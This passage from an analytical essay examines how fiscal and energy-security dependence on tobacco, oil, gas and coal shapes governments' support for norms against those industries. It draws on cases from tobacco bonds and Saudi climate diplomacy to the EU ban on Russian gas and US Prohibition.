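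Many states then borrowed against the payments. A state typically transfers its right to future payments to a special corporation, which sells bonds to investors and gives the state the cash immediately. In principle this reduces the state's dependence, because the investors take the risk that people will smoke less, but governments often spent the cash quickly after pledging decades of income. In 2014 the news organisation ProPublica found that governments had raised about $3 billion from one especially costly type of tobacco bond, which requires no payment until it matures, and had promised to repay $64 billion.

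The states' common interest with Philip Morris became visible in March 2003, when a judge in Madison County, Illinois, ordered the company to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, Philip Morris had to post a $12 billion bond. It said it could not raise that much, might have to file for bankruptcy, and might miss a payment of about $2.6 billion due to the states in April. More than thirty attorneys general, whose offices had sued the company a few years earlier, asked the court to accept a smaller bond. The judge reduced it to about $6.8 billion, and Philip Morris made its payment to the states. The Illinois Supreme Court threw out the verdict in 2005.

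The attorneys general asked a court to keep Philip Morris in business without defending smoking or praising the company. They had spent the 1990s describing its conduct as fraud and could continue to do so. The episode also frightened investors. When New York and California sold tobacco bonds later in 2003, they had to offer support from their own budgets in case the cigarette payments fell short, so their taxpayers again bore the risk that fewer people would smoke.

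## Oil and gas revenue in the budgets of producer states

No government that taxed cigarettes depended on them as much as Iraq depends on oil. Oil supplied about 90 percent of the Iraqi government's revenue in 2024, and it pays the salaries and pensions of millions of people. Iraq has very few other taxes, so it can't replace that money by raising them.

Oil can finance a whole state because it yields so much resource rent, the part of the selling price left after all production costs, including a normal profit for investors. If a barrel sells for $70 and costs $15 to produce, including that profit, the rent is $55. A government that owns the oil can keep nearly all of this and still find companies willing to pump. Oilfields can't move abroad, so the fear of departing investors that Lindblom and Block described matters less. The government is usually the industry's main beneficiary, and it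 defends the industry to protect its own revenue.

### How rent buys loyalty

In a 1970 essay on Iran, the economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term rentier state for a country that regularly receives large rents from abroad. In 1987, the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition to states where only a few people produce the rent and the government receives most of it and hands it out. Citizens get public jobs, cheap fuel and free health care, and pay little tax. Beblawi thought that people who pay little tax demand less say in government.

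A ruler who loses oil and gas rent has to cut what people receive, tax them, or both, so the loss threatens the regime as well as its programmes. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, wages and benefits. Under the earlier rule, such a government would value *R*, the revenue lost, at much more than its face value, because the money also keeps it in office.

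In a 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, even after he controlled for income and religion. He also found signs that low taxes, generous spending and well-funded security forces all contributed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, some from 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil had not generally made them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the effect appears only from the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and began to keep most of the rent.

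Saudi Arabia also counts against the theory's claim about taxes. It introduced a value-added tax in 2018 and tripled the rate to 15 percent in 2020, without offering national elections or facing serious unrest. A secure regime may be able to raise replacement revenue at less political risk than Beblawi's argument implies.

### How much of the budget comes from oil and gas

Saudi oil revenue was 446.3 billion riyals, or $119 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. That was 52 percent of public income, according to the finance ministry figures in Muser Press' *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026). The other shares in the table come from official national figures that cover different levels of government, so small differences between countries mean little.

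| State | Share of government revenue from oil and gas | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | about 90% | 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | 52% | January–September 2026 |
| Norway | about 30% | 2024 |
| Nigeria | about 25% | January–August 2025 |
| Russia | about 23% | 2025 |

This measure is misleading for Norway, which ranks above Nigeria and Russia but saves its oil income and could go without it for years. Nigeria's share was well over half in the early 2010s. It has since fallen, partly because its oil industry did badly, and oil still earns most of Nigeria's foreign currency. Russia's share was 30 percent in 2024. Its oil and gas revenue fell by about a quarter the next year, while the government was paying for a war, and in January 2026 the government raised value-added tax from 20 to 22 percent.

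A more useful number for a finance minister is the fiscal breakeven oil price, the price at which the budget would balance. Suppose oil revenue *O* is proportional to the price *P*, and the budget has a deficit *D*. To close the deficit without cutting spending or raising other taxes, oil revenue has to rise from *O* to *O* + *D*, so the breakeven price is

*P*\* = *P*(1 + *D*/*O*)

The International Monetary Fund (IMF 2026) projects that Saudi Arabia's revenue will be 23.5 percent of GDP in 2026 and its spending 27.2 percent, a deficit of 3.7 percent. If oil supplies 52 percent of revenue over the whole year, oil revenue (*O*) is about 12.2 percent of GDP. To balance the budget, the oil price would have to be 1 + 3.7/12.2, or about 1.3, times its actual level. Brent crude traded at about $96 a barrel in early June (The National 2026). If it averaged $90 over the year, the breakeven price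 would be about $117. This rough estimate is probably somewhat high, since the kingdom charges a higher royalty rate when the price is high.

The quantity of oil sold matters as much as the price. In October 2025 the IMF's regional director, Jihad Azour, said that another million barrels a day would improve the Saudi budget balance by 3.2 percent of GDP (Abu Omar and Bercetche, 2025, *Saudi fiscal outlook hinges on oil price recovery, production growth, IMF says*). At that rate, an extra 1.2 million barrels a day would have closed the 2026 deficit, if the added supply didn't lower the price. A successful campaign against fossil fuels would reduce both the price and the quantity sold.

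Governments can survive oil prices below their fiscal breakeven. Saudi Arabia's public debt is only about a third of GDP, so the kingdom can borrow, and it has already cut back some of its most ambitious building projects. Benjamin Young of the rating agency S&P names Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as states with enough assets to absorb a sharp fall in revenue (Alagos, 2026, *Fiscal breakeven oil prices seen as key differentiator in GCC outlook*). Iraq has no comparable savings.

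### What a fast transition would cost them

In 2021 the think tank Carbon Tracker compared the oil industry's expected sales with what it could sell if the world cut emissions quickly. It estimated that with those cuts, forty petrostates would receive about $9 trillion less over two decades than they expected, an average loss of 46 percent. In the faster transition described in the International Energy Agency's *Net Zero by 2050*, from the same year, yearly income from oil and gas in producer economies falls from about $1,800 a person to $450 by the 2030s.

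If Saudi Arabia lost 46 percent of its present oil revenue, its budget would be short by another 5.6 percent of GDP. To make up the difference, its other revenue, now about 11 percent of GDP, would have to grow by half. That is within reach, since the Gulf states together doubled their non-oil revenue to about $260 billion, according to S&P figures that Alagos reports. But doing so took a decade, during which oil still funded most government spending. They would therefore find a twenty-year transition politically easier than a five-year one.

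The losses would also be uneven. The members of OPEC, the group of oil exporters that Saudi Arabia leads, can produce oil most cheaply, so in the International Energy Agency's scenario their share of the world's shrinking supply rises from just over a third to more than half by 2050. Saudi Arabia could therefore hope to be one of the last sellers, but producers with expensive oil and little savings could not.

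The Gulf states recently lost some of their exports to war. Fighting that began in February 2026 disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that by October the IMF expected Gulf economies to shrink by 4.8 percent that year. *IMF identifies 6 buffers helping Gulf economies withstand oil shocks* (Arab News, 2026) reports that Iraq and Bahrain faced the most severe contractions, while large reserves and export routes that avoid the strait protected others. The comparison with a transition away from oil is imperfect because the war raised the price of the oil that still got through. The IMF found in July that higher prices had more than made up for Saudi Arabia's lost volumes.

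### Fossil fuels at the climate conferences

Producer states have defended this revenue at the yearly UN climate conferences (COPs), where governments have been negotiating what amounts to an international norm against fossil fuels. The UN climate regime had largely not focused on fossil fuels until the 2021 Glasgow conference, according to *COP26 and the dynamics of anti-fossil fuel norms* (van Asselt and Green, 2023).

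At COP28 in Dubai in December 2023, more than a hundred countries wanted the agreement to call for a phase-out of fossil fuels. OPEC's secretary general, Haitham Al Ghais, wrote to members and allies urging them to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels rather than emissions. The final agreement called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". Its next paragraph listed carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air, among the technologies to speed up. Producers like carbon capture because it would let their customers keep burning fuel.

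The producers never got the Dubai wording repealed, but they prevented governments from building on it. At COP29 in Baku, a Saudi delegate said the Arab countries would accept no text that singled out fossil fuels. Several governments then rejected a weak draft on following up the Dubai pledge, and the conference postponed the matter. At COP30 in Belém, more than eighty countries backed a roadmap for the transition. Daily Sabah's *COP31 in Türkiye seen as opportunity to revive climate action* notes that the final document contained no firm commitment to leave fossil fuels. Brazil, the host, pursued the roadmap as a voluntary project.

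COP31 was held in Antalya in November 2026 under joint Turkish and Australian leadership. An early draft of its agreement included a faster phase-out of fossil fuels, according to The Queenslander's *‘Strong language’: Bowen launches bold climate agenda* (2026). The second draft dropped it, and about 130 countries considered confronting Saudi Arabia to restore it, according to Outlook India's *COP31 Stalls* (2026). Chris Bowen, the Australian minister in charge of the negotiations, later recalled the Saudi position on the fossil fuel wording as "these words must be out", according to Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #7* (2026). The final draft referred to the Dubai agreement as a whole without naming fossil fuels, but it set a target and a deadline for carbon capture.

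The European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected that draft in the last hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), and the conference ended without a main political agreement. BNN Bloomberg's *OPEC blames EU for COP31 collapse* (2026) quotes Al Ghais as saying that the oil producers "were not the Parties that walked out". He is right about who refused the final text, but Saudi Arabia had no reason to refuse it because the words it objected to had already been removed. Negotiators from several regions told Reuters that Saudi officials had unusually close access to the two presidencies. Murat Kurum, the Turkish president of the conference, replied that the presidencies had dealt with all parties.

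The conferences work by consensus because governments have never adopted the draft rule on voting. Oil exporters opposed majority voting at the first conference in 1995. Consensus requires that no state formally objects, so a single determined state can block a decision that nearly two hundred others accept. A chair can occasionally overrule an objection, as the Mexican president of the 2010 conference did with Bolivia's, but overruling the world's largest oil exporter would be much harder. Blocking a new text leaves the old one in force, so consensus favours governments that are content with the status quo, but it also protects the Dubai wording from repeal.

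Papua New Guinea and Mexico have proposed allowing decisions by a three-quarters majority as a last resort. With 198 parties, blocking a decision would then take about fifty votes instead of one. The conference set the proposal aside again on its opening day in Antalya, according to *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026).

Even so, 130 votes would not have been enough, because three-quarters of 198 is 149. The 130 may also be too high. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, list negotiating groups that didn't support the roadmap and that together include more than a hundred developing countries. They rely on unnamed sources and blame the EU for the collapse, and a group's position doesn't bind each of its members. Their account does show that Saudi Arabia wasn't alone. India, which imports most of its oil, also resisted. Consensus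 increases the influence of oil exporters, but majority voting alone would not have passed the roadmap.

Anna Jacobs of the Arab Gulf States Institute connects Saudi conduct to the budget. She told AFP that the war had hit tourism and aviation, two sectors meant to replace oil, and that she wasn't surprised the kingdom had become more aggressive about the wording. But the non-oil share of Saudi GDP grew from 45 percent in 2016 to 55 percent in 2025, and Saudi negotiators fought the same wording throughout. Either diversification has to go much further before it changes a government's position, or the government expects to need oil revenue to pay for it.

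### Producers that stopped licensing

A few producer states have limited their own oil and gas production. In December 2020 Denmark, then the EU's largest oil producer, cancelled its next licensing round and decided to end all production in its part of the North Sea by 2050. The government estimated the total cost at about 13 billion kroner. By then, North Sea revenue had fallen to well under 1 percent of Danish public revenue, and the French company Total had pulled out of the licensing round, leaving only one applicant.

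Oil and gas supplied roughly 8 percent of Britain's public revenue in the mid-1980s but only about 0.4 percent in 2024–25. In November 2025 the government confirmed that it would not issue licences to explore new fields. It also announced certificates that allow companies to drill near fields already in production, a concession to an industry that employs many people in north-east Scotland. It continued to tax North Sea profits at 78 percent.

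Denmark and Costa Rica founded the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance in 2021 for governments that want to end production. Its core members, which have to stop new licensing, include France, Ireland, Sweden, Portugal, Greenland, Quebec and Wales. Together the core members produce between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of the world's oil, nearly all of it Danish. California, an associate member with weaker obligations, adds about 0.3 percent. New Zealand, a former associate member, repealed its ban on offshore exploration in 2025. This pattern is consistent with revenue deciding which governments join, but also with countries that have little oil simply caring more about the climate.

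Colombia is a better test, because oil and coal together bring in around half of its earnings from goods exports. Under Gustavo Petro, president from 2022 to 2026, it stopped granting new exploration contracts. The policy was affordable because Petro left existing contracts alone. A new contract typically takes a decade or more to produce much oil, so most of the lost revenue would have gone to later governments, as with Britain's generational ban on cigarettes.

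No government that gets a large share of its revenue from oil has cut production from working fields to limit climate change. OPEC members regularly cut production, but they do so to raise the price of oil.

### Why Norway still drills

If fiscal dependence were the main obstacle to ending oil and gas production, Norway should have been the first producer to stop. The state puts its oil and gas income into a fund that invests only abroad, a model used in some proposals for an AI wealth fund. By the end of 2025 the fund held more than 20 trillion kroner, or over 3.5 million for each inhabitant. A 2001 budget rule lets governments spend only the fund's expected real return, now set at 3 percent a year on average.

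This arrangement separates the budget from current production. Norway's oil and gas income has recently been around 650 billion kroner a year. Losing one year of that income would make the fund 650 billion smaller and reduce the spending allowed under the rule by about 20 billion in each later year, or roughly 1 percent of the state budget. Losing a decade of production would reduce spending noticeably, but Norway could plan for it.

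Yet in January 2026 the government awarded more than fifty new production licences. Part of the reason is that production remains very profitable, and Norway still wants the revenue despite its wealth. Norway taxes petroleum profits at 78 percent and lets companies deduct exploration costs at the same rate, so the state in effect pays most of the cost of a dry well. The industry and its suppliers employ about 200,000 people, many of them on the west coast, and the two parties that have led nearly every recent government support it. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Norway has also supplied around 30 percent of the EU's gas imports. In terms of the earlier rule, the fund has made *R* − *R′* much less urgent, but *G* is still large, and *S* now includes the security of Norway's allies.

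Norway joined the EU and the island states in objecting to the Antalya draft (Goodfellow 2026, *The COP We Need #6*), which had no wording on fossil fuels. The Norwegian government gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and gas and had issued new licences ten months earlier. Its savings may have made it easier to support the norm in public, but they haven't stopped it from looking for more oil.

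### When fiscal strain helps a campaign

Norway's fund has sold some oil shares for financial reasons. In March 2019 the government announced that the fund would drop companies that only explore for and produce oil and gas, which it said would reduce the country's exposure to the oil price. Norway's dependence on oil was an argument for selling, because a state that already relies on oil revenue has less reason than other investors to own oil companies.

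Blondeel, Colgan and Van de Graaf (2019) argue in *What Drives Norm Success?* that a norm spreads better when it also solves a problem that governments or investors already have. They call this "problem linkage". It can work by persuading someone who cares about both goals, or by bringing together people who share neither. They illustrate the second route with American Prohibition, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because it was good for business.

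Blondeel and colleagues examined two campaigns over time, looking separately at whether institutions endorsed each norm and whether behaviour changed. The first campaign opposes fossil fuel subsidies. In the 1980s the IMF and the World Bank objected to these subsidies mainly because they strained budgets. The environmental argument appeared in the early 1990s. Environment ministers of the G7 rich countries discussed it in 1994, but their leaders took no action. In 2009, with budgets under pressure after the financial crisis, G20 leaders pledged to phase the subsidies out. More than forty countries later began reforms. According to an International Energy Agency estimate that Blondeel and colleagues cite, subsidies to consumers came to $493 billion in 2014 and would have been 24 percent higher without the reforms made since 2009.

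The second campaign asks investors to sell their fossil fuel shares. It began at Swarthmore College in the United States in 2011 as a moral demand, and Harvard, Stanford and Brown rejected full divestment. Blondeel and colleagues date its wider success from 2015, when Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, warned that climate policy could leave investors with assets they couldn't use. By May 2019 the movement counted 1,056 institutions with $8.77 trillion in assets, though little of that money had ever been in fossil fuels. Norway's sale covered about 150 companies but only 1.2 percent of the fund's shares. Blondeel and colleagues found no systematic evidence that divestment had made it more expensive for the industry to raise money.

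The paper presents its two cases as a first check on the idea rather than a proof. The oil price also fell sharply in 2014, which shrinks subsidies without any reform by narrowing the gap between the subsidized price and the market price. Later events suggest that much of the progress was fragile. *From Lock-In to Phase-Out* (Drake, 2025) puts total government support for fossil fuels at more than $1.6 trillion in 2022, though this figure includes aid to producers and so isn't comparable with the one for 2014. In Drake's study of 28 rich countries between 2010 and 2021, governments that favoured free markets tended to raise fossil fuel subsidies, while those committed to environmental protection tended to reduce them. This finding fits poorly with the argument from fiscal interest, since one would expect free-market parties to welcome a chance to cut wasteful spending.

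Cutting a subsidy also visibly hurts the people who benefit from it. When Mexico ended its control of petrol prices on 1 January 2017, prices rose by 20 percent and protesters blocked highways within hours. Reform is even riskier in petrostates, where cheap fuel is often part of what citizens receive in place of a vote. Yet governments short of money have a strong reason to attempt it, and the IMF recommended energy subsidy reform to Saudi Arabia again in July 2026.

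An oil exporter can follow that advice without accepting the rest of the campaign. When Saudi drivers and power stations pay more for fuel, they use less of it, and the kingdom can export the barrels they save at the world price. The subsidy falls and the budget improves, but the country may pump as much oil as before.

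## Energy security in countries that need the fuel

Japan produces almost no oil or gas, so its government has no drilling revenue to protect. Yet in March 2026, after war had closed the Strait of Hormuz to normal tanker traffic, it decided to let older, less efficient coal plants run at full capacity for up to a year because the country needed the electricity. This kind of strategic dependence leaves a government little time, because a country short of gas in January has only what is in storage and what it can buy that month.

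### From a shortage to a change of policy

People barely reduce their fuel use in the first months after a price rise, because they can't quickly replace a boiler or a car. This makes shortages expensive. If users cut consumption by 1 percent for every 10 percent increase in price, the price has to double before demand falls by 10 percent. Smokers also respond little to price rises, which makes cigarette taxes profitable for governments.

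A gas shortage also raises the price of electricity. A gas plant that turns half the energy in its fuel into power needs two megawatt-hours of gas for each megawatt-hour of electricity. If gas rises from €20 to €150 per megawatt-hour, the fuel cost of that electricity rises from €40 to €300. In European wholesale markets, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand generally sets the price for all the others, so customers pay more even when much of their power comes from wind. Coal plants become relatively cheap to run, and each megawatt-hour they produce in place of gas leaves two megawatt-hours of gas for homes and factories that can't switch fuels.

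Households face higher bills, factories warn of closures, and both blame the government. Under the earlier rule, closing a coal plant now means giving up much more growth (*G*) and security (*S*) for about the same benefit (*B*). A minister can therefore reopen a plant without thinking any better of coal. How officials explain the decision is some evidence of whether the norm has survived. Finnemore and Sikkink treat excuses as a sign that a norm exists, and a minister who apologizes for burning coal and gives a date for stopping still accepts that burning it needs an excuse.

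### Europe in 2022

Russia supplied 40 percent of the EU's pipeline gas in 2021, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU approves plan to phase out Russian gas imports by 2028* (2025). It cut off most of those deliveries after invading Ukraine in February 2022. Gas prices reached up to eight times the average of previous years, and eleven member states declared an energy crisis under EU rules, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/261* (2026), the law that later banned Russian gas.

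Robert Habeck, then Germany's economy minister and a Green whose party wanted to end coal power by 2030, called the return to coal bitter but necessary. The government brought more than a dozen fossil fuel plants back to the market, along with several units from a separate reserve, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany plans to ready coal and oil power plants for gas emergency* (2026). Ministers also softened what they said abroad. In May 2022, the G7 countries promised to stop financing most fossil fuel projects overseas by the end of the year. A month later, at a summit in Germany, their leaders agreed that public investment in gas could be appropriate as a temporary response to the crisis.

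Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It opened its first that December. Between September 2021 and early 2023, EU governments also set aside roughly €650 billion to protect households and firms from high energy prices, according to the think tank Bruegel. Some of this money made fossil fuels cheaper to use, despite the G20's 2009 pledge to phase out such subsidies.

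The return to coal was brief. EU coal generation rose by about 7 percent in 2022 and fell by about a quarter the next year. By 2024 coal supplied less than a tenth of the EU's electricity. The German rules for the returning plants expired in March 2024, a few months after Germany ended its caps on gas and electricity prices. The import terminals stayed, because the companies that built them want to use them for decades. The EU built terminals even as it cut its yearly gas imports by more than 60 billion cubic metres between 2022 and 2024.

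### The shocks of 2025 and 2026

The last major contract for moving Russian gas across Ukraine to the EU expired on 1 January 2025. The EU had prepared for this, and the European Parliament and Council cite the outcome as evidence that good preparation can prevent disruption. Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova that had relied on the same route, had no such preparation. Homes there lost heating, and the region's main power station switched to coal.

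The next shock, the Iran war, was much larger. About a fifth of the world's oil and LNG trade passes through the Strait of Hormuz, most of it bound for Asia. *Iran war analysis* (Gabbatiss, 2026) counted 185 measures that sixty governments had announced by about a month into the war. At least 28 countries had cut fuel taxes and another 17 had capped fuel prices. At least eight planned to burn more coal or to review their plans to phase it out.

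South Korea removed a rule that had limited coal plants to 80 percent of their capacity, and Thailand began restarting two coal plants that it had closed the year before (Fortune, 2026). Both measures could be temporary. *Coal power plants restart abroad as war blocks gas exports* (Storrow, 2026) reports that Italian officials proposed delaying the end of coal power by 13 years, much longer than an emergency would last.

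Germany was more cautious than it had been in 2022. By early November its gas storage had missed a target of at least 70 percent full, and the government was discussing a draft law to keep coal and oil plants on standby. Operators would have to stock enough coal for 30 days at full output, but could use the plants only after the government had formally declared a gas shortage. The law would expire in March 2028. Energy companies wanted reserve coal plants back in the market to bring prices down, which the draft would not allow. The economy minister, Katherina Reiche, similarly said a new national gas reserve would "insure us not against high prices, but against crisis situations".

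In September, France asked for a one-year pause in the EU's rules on methane from imported fuels, according to EUalive's *Faced with supply crisis, Europe prepares to pause methane import rules*.

Permission to burn more coal did not lead to a worldwide return to coal. CREA's *Global fossil power generation fell after the Hormuz closure* found that in the first month after the closure, coal generation fell in the United States, India, the EU, Turkey and South Africa, and rose by 2 percent in China. One month is a short period, and the weather affects demand. But a June report from the University of Maryland, CGS's *Accelerating the Transition Away from Fossil Fuels* (2026), found that renewable power had replaced most of the oil and gas that power stations lost. China's solar exports in March were 49 percent above their previous record.

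The United States exports both gas and coal, so it had less reason than Japan to fear running out. Its government has nonetheless used emergency powers to keep coal plants open. In *Learn more about Emergency Response*, the US Department of Energy describes one order, for Colorado, as saving "affordable, beautiful, clean coal generation". Another order, in November, kept coal generation running in the Midwest before winter. The department also offered up to $500 million for coal plants and export facilities under a law meant for national defence, according to Power Technology's *DoE turns to coal for baseload reliability and supply chain resilience* (2026). German ministers presented coal as a regrettable exception, while American officials praised it on security grounds. The norm against coal survived the shortage better in Germany, even though Germany was at greater risk of running out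 of gas.

### Who joined the coal alliance

Britain and Canada launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance at the UN climate conference in 2017. Its members promise to phase out existing coal power and to build no new coal plants, except for plants that capture their carbon dioxide. Supporters welcomed it as a new norm against fossil fuels. *Prospects for powering past coal* (Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2019) examined how much the promises would achieve and what kind of government made them.

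They estimated when each coal plant would have closed anyway, using the average lifetime of plants in its country, and compared that with the closure date its government had promised. The earlier closures would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes (Gt) of carbon dioxide between 2019 and 2050. Coal plants already operating around the world were set to emit about 242 Gt, roughly 150 times as much. Depending on how long plants last, the saving could be anywhere from 0.1 to 4.5 Gt. The 1.6 Gt estimate also assumes that clean power replaces the coal, and it falls by half if gas does.

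The saving was small because the alliance's members had little coal power to give up. Its 30 national governments and 22 states, provinces and cities had 4.4 percent of the world's coal capacity, and 24 of them had no operating coal plants. Many of the others promised to close their plants at about the age when coal plants usually close.

Jewell and colleagues then compared members with non-members among the 69 countries that got at least 1 percent of their electricity from coal, of which only 14 had joined. Members used and mined less coal, and their plants were older, with a median age of 33 years compared with 12 in China. Their electricity demand had grown by an average of 1.5 percent in ten years, while China's had more than doubled. They were also richer, and their governments scored higher on an index of transparency and freedom from corruption. In a statistical model with eleven characteristics,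 a country's coal share and its score on this index were enough to give the best simple prediction of membership.

Countries with dirtier air, which had more to gain from closing coal plants, were not more likely to join the alliance. Jewell and colleagues concluded that how little a government must give up to join may matter more than the benefits of membership. The comparison includes only 14 members, and the characteristics it examines tend to occur together, so it can't establish which of them caused governments to join. Several governments had also planned to give up coal before the alliance existed. Even so, the results fit the earlier concern that the first governments to adopt a norm are mostly those with the least to lose.

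Low costs were not enough by themselves, however. Some governments protect small, ageing coal industries with subsidies. In *Exploring Enablers for an Ambitious Coal Phaseout*, Brutschin, Schenuit and colleagues (2022) examined plant closures rather than promises and found that capable governments had retired more coal, including plants less than thirty years old. They did not claim that capability caused the closures. They also described how governments had overcome resistance by enforcing environmental rules, letting cheaper power drive coal out of the market, and paying companies and regions. Germany, for example, offered its coal regions €40 billion.

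The alliance has since attracted countries that depend more on coal, so membership is not limited to governments with little at stake. Germany, which joined in 2019, had about as much coal capacity as all the earlier members combined. Greece, Chile and Ukraine followed. By April 2022 the alliance had 48 national members with 6.1 percent of the world's coal-fired electricity (Bi, Bauer and Jewell, 2023, *Coal-exit alliance must confront freeriding sectors to propel Paris-aligned momentum*). The United States joined in December 2023 and South Korea in November 2025. In the 2019 model, only five large coal users had more than a 5 percent chance of joining, and South Korea was not one of them.

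But membership did not protect the norm for long when supplies ran short. Joining is easy for a government until it has to close a plant it needs. South Korea lifted its cap on coal plants four months after joining. Italy had promised as a member to stop using coal by 2025, but its officials proposed the 13-year delay. The United States changed its policy after a change of government.

Bi and colleagues also used a model of the world's energy system to forecast each country's coal use, and from that and its income they estimated its chance of joining the alliance. They put the chance that every country would join at less than 5 percent. In their main scenario, 182 countries, including China, join by mid-century, but they promise to give up coal only for electricity. As power stations stop buying coal, its price falls, and other users burn 0.54 units more for every unit that the power stations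 give up. Most of that extra use is inside the member countries, in industries and fuels that the promise doesn't cover. The alliance would achieve little more than 1 percent of the reduction in coal needed to limit warming to 1.5°C, compared with about half if its members gave up coal for all purposes. The amount of extra coal use depends on the model's forecast that coal will become a cheap source of liquid fuel, which few countries have tried on a large scale.

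### How Russian gas became disreputable

Energy security can also help a campaign. In the regulation's preamble, the European Parliament and Council accuse Russia of using gas as a "political weapon" and call the country and its energy companies unreliable trading partners. They cite January 2009, when Russia cut off gas flowing through Ukraine. Eighteen current member states lost supplies, and some received no gas for nearly two weeks. They also object that income from gas sales could help pay for the war in Ukraine.

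The security argument was therefore available long before 2022, but Germany and Russia still opened the first Nord Stream pipeline in 2011. European governments knew the risk and kept buying because the gas was cheap and seemed likely to keep coming. The invasion and the supply cuts that followed changed their minds. By 2024, Russia's share of the EU's pipeline gas had fallen to about 11 percent, Norway was the largest supplier, and the EU's LNG market had doubled in three years. The EU adopted its ban on Russian gas in January 2026, when most of the dependence was already gone, just as many members of the coal alliance promised to give up coal when they had little left.

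The ban takes effect in stages. The date depends on the type of gas and on when the buyer signed the contract.

| Contract | Ban on LNG | Ban on pipeline gas |
|---|---|---|
| Signed after 17 June 2025 | 18 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 |
| Up to one year, signed before 17 June 2025 | 25 April 2026 | 17 June 2026 |
| Over one year, signed before 17 June 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 30 September 2027, or 1 November 2027 where a country may miss its gas storage target |

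Some landlocked countries that lost their usual supply route may also keep receiving short-term pipeline deliveries until the later dates. Once an emergency has been formally declared, the European Commission can suspend the ban in the affected countries for up to four weeks at a time.

Companies have kept buying Russian gas while the law still allows it. The EU spent €10.2 billion on gas from Russia's Arctic in 2026, and its ports expected 17 cargoes in November, up from ten in October, according to Euronews' *EU spends €10.2 billion on Russian Arctic gas ahead of import ban* (2026). Four of every five tons that the Yamal plant shipped between January and October went to the EU, according to Kirk's *The EU’s Russian Gas Ban Is Coming* (2026). Slovakia has asked a court to overturn the ban. The EU's condemnation of Russian gas alone did not stop the trade, so the law's deadlines matter.

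In October 2026 the European Commission said its ban on Russian gas would go ahead however the war in Ukraine ended, EconoTimes' *EU Says Russian Gas Phase-Out Will Stand Regardless of Ukraine War* reports. This suggests that distrust of Russia as a supplier has become a reason for the ban, separate from the wish to punish the invasion.

Renewable energy gained new supporters who wanted energy security. In February 2022, Christian Lindner, Germany's finance minister and the leader of a free-market party, called renewables "freedom energies". The EU law likewise treats wind and solar power as ways to reduce dependence on other countries. This is another case of the problem linkage that Blondeel and colleagues describe, because a minister who cares little about the climate can support wind power to avoid buying Russian gas.

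### Needing heat without needing Russian gas

Europe's break with Russia shows the difference between needing a function, such as heat or electricity, a product that provides it, such as gas, and a particular supplier, such as Russia. The EU replaced most of its Russian pipeline gas within three years, but its homes still need heat, and many still get it from gas bought elsewhere.

Suppose a country uses 100 units of gas and gets 40 of them from one supplier. In the first winter after a break, it can buy 15 units elsewhere, save 10 and replace 5 by burning coal. That leaves it 10 units short, so some factories have to close. Three years later it can buy 25 units elsewhere, save 10 and replace the last 5 with wind power and heat pumps. It no longer needs the supplier, though it still buys 85 units of gas. *S* in the earlier rule should therefore include only the loss that remains after the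 government has used every substitute available in time. An industry that wants protection has a reason to present the loss of its product as the loss of the function it serves.

Japan can generate electricity from several sources. Before the crisis, LNG supplied about a third of its electricity. Policy Magazine's *The Hormuz Trap* describes coal as the immediate substitute and the faster restart of nuclear reactors as the more important change. Restarting the reactors that Japan shut after the 2011 Fukushima disaster has become easier to justify because they reduce its need for imported gas.

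A substitute can also make a country less secure. Asian governments had promoted LNG as a cleaner fuel than coal, but about 83 percent of the LNG that passes through the Strait of Hormuz goes to Asia. NUS Middle East Institute's *Energy at Risk* concludes that the policy looks fragile in hindsight. Concern about energy security helps a campaign against a fuel mainly when the fuel is imported and its replacement is produced at home. China and India can mine most of the coal they need, so the same concern gives them a reason to keep burning it. Urgewald's *The Global Coal Exit List 2026* (2026) found more than 740 gigawatts of new coal power in planning, 88 percent of it by companies from these two countries.

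Governments also find it easier to agree on changing how they meet a need than on condemning a product. *After the COP31 Collapse, the ETC Pins Hopes on Coalitions* (Shales, 2026) notes that a separate pledge on electrification survived when COP31 failed to agree on a main text. Through electrification, governments can reduce oil and gas use without having to agree on a text that names either fuel.

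Solar power also creates a new dependence, since China makes most of the world's solar panels. But a country that can't buy gas starts to run short as soon as its storage is empty, while one that can't buy new panels can't expand its solar power as planned but will still get electricity from its existing panels for decades.

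## Governments that gave up industries they depended on

Most of the governments described so far have protected the industries they depend on, but some have closed them. Stigma is therefore not always futile against an industry that provides a large share of a government's revenue. The United States and Russia both banned alcohol after relying on revenue from it for decades, British India stopped selling opium to China, and Britain outlawed a slave trade in which its ships led the world.

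### Alcohol and the income tax in the United States

For several decades before the First World War, liquor taxes supplied about a third of American federal revenue, second only to customs duties. The temperance movement had wanted a national ban since the mid-nineteenth century, but Congress did not send the states a Prohibition amendment until December 1917. In *The Price of Prohibition*, Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994) attribute the timing to the income tax.

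In 1913, U.S. taxes on incomes and profits raised $35 million, while customs duties and liquor taxes together raised $549 million. In October 1917 Congress passed a war tax law that it expected to raise $2.5 billion a year, and two months later it approved the Prohibition amendment. Income taxes raised $2.3 billion in 1918, nearly four times as much as customs and liquor combined. They had outgrown liquor revenue within a few years, even though liquor revenue had not collapsed. Another tax also outgrew British tobacco duty, but that took seventy years.

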